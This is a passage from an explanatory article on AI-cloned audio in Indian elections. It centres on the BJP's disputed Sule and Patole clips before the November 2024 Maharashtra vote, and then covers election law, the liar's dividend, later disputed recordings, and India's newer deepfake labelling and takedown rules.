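Section 126 of the Representation of the People Act, India's main law on running elections, restricts campaigning in the 48 hours before polls close. In that period, nobody may display "election matter" to the public in a polling area by cinema, television or "other similar apparatus". Election matter means anything intended or calculated to affect the result. Voting in Maharashtra ended at 6 pm on 20 November, so the restriction began at 6 pm on 18 November. The BJP's first post came almost 29 hours into the restricted period.

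The posts look like election matter, particularly because Tawde shared two of the recordings with a message about how people would vote the next day. It is debatable whether X counts as an apparatus similar to television, because the wording is older than social media. The section more clearly covers television channels that played the clips, though they could argue that they were reporting an allegation rather than trying to influence anyone. The Election Commission of India's manual on the code of conduct for campaigns also lists a February 2020 advisory to parties and candidates about these 48 hours.

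A second rule, issued on 6 May 2024 during the national election, dealt with deepfakes directly. The Commission told parties to remove fake content from their social media accounts within three hours, according to Inc42's *ECI Directs Political Parties To Remove Fake Content From Social Media*. BOOM's *ECI Cracks Down On Deepfakes, Sets 3-Hour Deadline For Fake Content Removal* reports that the Commission also told parties not to let their official accounts spread deepfakes that broke existing rules. The Commission did not ban AI tools. A BJP delegation had gone to the Commission a week before the rule was issued to demand urgent measures against deepfakes.

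The instruction seems to have remained in place after the national election. *Social Media fake news and hate speech* (2024), from the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi, and dated 31 August, still includes the advice on AI and applies the code of conduct to parties' posts. It does not treat such posts as political advertisements, which need official approval before they run, so the BJP would not have had to submit the clips for approval before posting them.

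According to the wording Deccan Herald quotes, the three hours start when a deepfake comes to a party's notice, and the party must also identify and warn the person responsible. If Sule's denial around midnight counted as notice, the BJP had until about 3 am to delete her clip, four hours before voting began. If the party could wait for evidence from fact-checkers, the deadline fell after voting had begun. The BJP didn't accept that the clips were fake, and Patra cited Ajit Pawar's recognition of Sule's voice as support for them, according to ThePrint. A denial alone can't be enough, or any politician could have a genuine recording taken down by calling it a fake, so someone had to rule on the dispute within hours. The Commission was the obvious body to do it, and it had complaints from both sides.

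There is no public record that the Election Commission ruled on any of the complaints or ordered the BJP to delete the posts, and no report that X removed or labelled them. SFLC.in's *BJP 2024 audio*, an entry on the posts by an Indian digital-rights group, lists no response from the Commission or X. It is unclear whether the posts are still online, but Baruah saved archived copies of all four.

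## What does the case show about election deepfakes in India?

By November 2024, cloned voices were a familiar part of Indian election campaigns. Parties mostly used them to promote their own leaders or mock their opponents, and little of the misinformation that fact-checkers dealt with involved AI. These clips stood out because the official account of a national party, the BJP, presented them as proof of a crime a few hours before voting. It is unknown whether they changed any votes. India has since tightened its rules on synthetic media, but the new rules work best when everyone agrees that a recording is synthetic, and the BJP never accepted that these clips were.

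### How common were deepfakes in 2024?

No full count of deepfakes exists for India's 2024 elections, only samples that researchers gathered in different ways. The DAU opened its WhatsApp line to the public in March 2024, less than a month before the first phase of the general election. Raina wrote after the election that the unit had reviewed hundreds of different audio and video files and found varying degrees of AI use in them, but she gave no exact figures.

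BOOM's *The Deceptive AI Tracker* includes a report on 258 election fact-checks that the site published between March and May 2024. Only 12 of them, about 5 per cent, dealt with AI-made content. Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard wrote in *Nature* in June 2024 that about 1 per cent of the viral messages they had collected from WhatsApp groups in Uttar Pradesh in late 2023 contained AI-generated material.

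None of these samples represents what the average voter saw. People send the DAU files they already suspect, and fact-checkers choose which claims to investigate. The WhatsApp study ended months before the general election and could easily have missed a good voice clone. But the figures suggest that old videos, false captions and invented quotes were a much bigger part of the problem than AI.

When people did use AI to deceive, they often used it to generate audio. Raina reported that the DAU saw fewer full deepfakes during the general election and more videos with synthetic audio, including many crude edits that used AI only for the voice. BOOM's tracker, which covers all topics and years, lists 102 AI claims about video, 89 about voices and 56 about images. Cloned speech may make up a larger share than those totals suggest, because several of the videos are real footage with an AI voice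 added.

Audio is popular partly because it is easier to fake than video. In a face swap, the software has to get the mouth, lighting and head movements right in every frame. Putting a cloned voice over existing footage avoids most of that work, and releasing only audio avoids all of it. Listeners also expect a leaked call to sound bad, so noise that hides the clone's faults can make it more convincing. As Raina noted, the noise also makes detection harder.

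The campaigns made far more synthetic speech than fact-checkers debunked. *WIRED* reported in May 2024 that they had placed more than 50 million calls with cloned voices in the two months before voting began. In Tamil Nadu, the ruling DMK party made AI videos of its late leader M. Karunanidhi, and the BJP used AI to translate Prime Minister Modi's speeches into other Indian languages. These campaigns were using the voices of their own side, though a voter could still be misled into thinking that a candidate had phoned in person.

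### What was unusual about the BJP's posts?

The BJP was not the first party to post a deepfake close to a vote. Al Jazeera reported that during voting in the state of Telangana in November 2023, an official Congress account on X posted a fake video in which K. T. Rama Rao, a leader of the state's governing party, seemed to ask people to vote for Congress. Parties also used AI for ridicule. BOOM found in December 2024 that the BJP and the Aam Aadmi Party had both shared scenes from the television comedy *Panchayat* with cloned voices.

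A viewer can recognise the *Panchayat* clips as jokes, and Rama Rao's supposed endorsement of his opponents was absurd enough to arouse suspicion. The Maharashtra clips were presented as private messages, so a voter couldn't check them against a public speech. They implicated named people in a serious crime, and SFLC.in records that the BJP called them "proof". They also fitted into a real criminal case with real suspects, which made the story more believable and much harder for a fact-checker to disprove in a day.

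The timing made this worse. Sule and Patole could deny the story overnight, but the public had no test results until voting was well under way.

### Did the clips change any votes?

The Mahayuti won easily. Its three main parties took 230 of the 288 seats, of which the BJP won 132, Shinde's Shiv Sena 57 and Ajit Pawar's NCP 41. The three main MVA parties won 46, with 20 for the Shiv Sena (UBT), 16 for Congress and 10 for the NCP (SP). The Mahayuti received about 48 per cent of the vote and the MVA about 34 per cent.

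The clips are very unlikely to have decided who governed. The Mahayuti would have had to lose more than 80 of its seats to fall short of a majority, and its success had other explanations. In the months after the MVA won 30 of the state's 48 seats in that June's general election, the state government began paying Rs 1,500 a month to more than two crore (20 million) women.

But the margin doesn't show whether the clips moved some votes. The Mahayuti would have won by a landslide without them, whether they gained it a percentage point or cost it one because voters resented what looked like a forgery. Smaller effects could still have mattered in close seats. Patole kept his own seat, Sakoli, by 208 votes, so he would have lost it if 105 of his voters had switched to the BJP's candidate. The clips may have nearly cost him the seat, helped him, or made no difference.

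To measure the clips' effect on the vote, researchers would need to know who heard them, who believed them and how those people would otherwise have voted. The fact-checks and news reports don't include this data. Simply comparing people who heard the clips with people who didn't would also be misleading, because followers of the BJP's account were more likely to hear them and already more likely to vote for the party.

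Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed Americans a made-up political scandal in different formats and found that deepfake video was no more convincing than fake audio or text. So the clips could have persuaded people, but perhaps no more than a forged chat would have. Persuading people to believe something is also easier than changing their vote. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 American field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mailings, and their best estimate of its average effect on voters' choices in general elections was zero. Neither study tested anything like an accusation of crime that Indian television repeated all day, so a larger effect in Maharashtra is possible.

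### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people caught on real recordings, because they can claim the recordings were made with AI. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. Sule's and Patole's denials were weak evidence by themselves, because a guilty person can issue the same denial as an innocent one.

A dispute in Tamil Nadu shows why a denial isn't enough to establish that a recording is fake. In April 2023 K. Annamalai, who then led the BJP in the state, publicised two recordings that he attributed to Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, the DMK government's finance minister. The speaker says in one that relatives of the chief minister had amassed a fortune, and praises the BJP in the other. Thiaga Rajan called the recordings fabricated and pointed out that software could now easily imitate a voice.

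The news site *Rest of World* had outside analysts examine both recordings. They judged the second to be authentic but could not agree on the first, which was noisy and of poor quality. If they were right about the second, Thiaga Rajan had called a genuine recording fake. This doesn't show that the first was genuine or that the speaker's claims in it are true. He was moved to another ministry in May 2023, so if he meant the denial to protect his position, it didn't fully succeed.

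In experiments on more than 15,000 American adults, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians gained support by falsely dismissing a scandal as misinformation when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had watched it on video. Leaked audio falls somewhere between text and video, because it records a person's voice but doesn't show them speaking, and good voice clones are now common enough to make a denial plausible.

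In October 2026 the BJP itself called a damaging recording AI-made. The Maratha activist Manoj Jarange had released the clip on 22 October. It seems to contain a conversation between BJP functionaries, according to Mid-Day's *Maharashtra* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Manoj Jarange Fears ₹500 Crore Audio Clip May Be Declared Fake* reports that a woman in the clip says Rs 500 crore, paid through Eknath Shinde's son, was meant to end Jarange's protests. Shinde denied taking money from anyone or paying anyone.

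The clip accuses Jarange, who released it. He insists that the recording is authentic but says that somebody made the allegation in it to destroy his movement. Both claims could be true, since a genuine recording can contain a false accusation. A genuine voice note from Mehta could also have contained one in 2024.

The BJP accused Shiv Sena (UBT) leader Sanjay Raut of faking the audio with AI, according to Hindustan Times' *BJP alleges Sanjay Raut faked AI audio on ₹500 crore payout* (2026). Raut said a BJP legislator had leaked it, and Jarange said Raut had nothing to do with it. Fadnavis asked why conversations from more than two years ago had surfaced now, according to Prokerala. His question seems inconsistent with his party's claim that the audio was an AI script, though he may only have meant the alleged conversations.

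Fadnavis announced a forensic examination the day after the release (Hindustan Times, *Fadnavis announces probe into viral clips linked to Maratha activist Jarange-Patil*, 2026). The police commissioner set up the investigating team on 26 October but gave it no deadline (Suryawanshi, *Mumbai Police form SIT to probe Rs 500-crore audio tape allegations*, 2026). The state's Congress president complained that the investigation could drag on indefinitely.

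No forensic result is public. By 4 November the team had written to Jarange asking for the clip, according to the Hindi news site Swarnim Pradesh (2026). He offered to hand it over and name his source, but wanted Fadnavis and Eknath Shinde to promise in front of journalists that the source's life would not be in danger.

The state government promised a much faster test than in 2024, but the police were still asking for the 2026 recording almost two weeks after its release. In 2024, the ED seized Mehta's disks within about a day of the BJP's posts. Politics may explain part of the difference, because the 2026 clip embarrassed the governing parties and the 2024 clips embarrassed their opponents. But in 2024 the state was also in the middle of an election, and federal agencies were already questioning Mehta.

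An official test may not end the argument either. *Manoj Jarange-Patil ₹500 Crore Audio Clip Row* (Mhamunkar) reports that Jarange said in advance that he feared the government would declare his clip a fabrication, and that he questioned the impartiality of the officer in charge. In 2024, a Kuki human-rights group went to the Supreme Court over recordings that allegedly linked N. Biren Singh, then chief minister of Manipur, to ethnic violence there. A private laboratory found a 93 per cent likelihood that the voice was his. The National Forensic Sciences University later concluded that the clips were manipulated, and in August 2026 the court ordered that the group receive the university's latest report, according to *Biren Singh Audio Clips Manipulated, Says NFSU Analysis* (Bakshi, 2026). The two findings could both be correct, because someone can edit a recording of a person's real voice.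 But getting this far took about two years, which is too slow for an election complaint that needs an answer within hours.

### What would the new rules require?

The Election Commission told parties in January 2025 to label AI-generated campaign material. In October 2025, before the election in Bihar, it issued more specific instructions. A label must cover at least 10 per cent of the visible area of an image or video, or the first 10 per cent of an audio clip's length. Parties must name whoever is responsible for the material and keep records of it. They may not use a person's voice without consent in a way that is likely to deceive voters. As in 2024, they have three hours to remove misleading AI content from their official accounts.

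These instructions would have made little difference to the BJP, which maintained the clips were real and so would have had no reason to label them. Even if it had labelled the Patole clip, the label would have had to last only half a second. The ban on deceptive voice cloning would apply if the clips were synthetic, but the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

National rules that came into force on 20 February 2026 make platforms more responsible for policing deepfakes. Platforms must detect and label deepfakes, and remove unlawful ones within three hours of being notified, according to Indicator (2026), a publication on digital deception. Large platforms must also ask users to declare whether their posts are synthetic, and check the answers with technical tools. The three-hour deadline, previously 36 hours, applies to orders from a court or an authorised government official. Platforms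 have two hours to act when a person complains that someone is impersonating them electronically.

If the BJP posted the same clips today, it would presumably declare them genuine, and X would have to check. X's tools might well flag the Sule clip but would probably give a less certain result for the five seconds attributed to Patole. If Sule complained at midnight, X would have until 2 am to decide whether the audio appeared to impersonate her. In practice, a private company would make the first decision, using the same kind of detectors as the fact-checkers but with far less time.

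A government official could also order the removal. But in November 2024 the BJP led the national government and was part of the state government, so officials who answered to the party or its allies would have been judging the party's own evidence. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a similar arrangement, a rule that would have let a central government unit identify false news about the government's own work. Sule could have gone to a court instead, but she would have needed an order in the middle of the night to get the clip removed before voting began.

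Critics think the new deadlines will lead platforms to remove too much. A platform that ignores a valid order can lose its protection from liability for what users post, but it faces no comparable penalty for deleting something genuine. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, warned that the deadlines leave no time for proper human review and push companies towards automatic removal. Indicator reports that the human-rights group WITNESS called the rules' enforcement mechanisms "technically unfit for purpose".

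The government replied that it wanted openness rather than censorship. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the electronics and information technology ministry, said in 2025 that the draft only asked people to label synthetic content, and that viewers could then make up their own minds. The ministry also dropped a proposal for labels covering 10 per cent of the screen, and exempted routine editing. This answers much of the criticism of labelling, but not of fast removal. Under the same deadlines, a politician caught on a genuine recording the night before an election could call it a clone, and a cautious platform might delete it before anyone had tested it.
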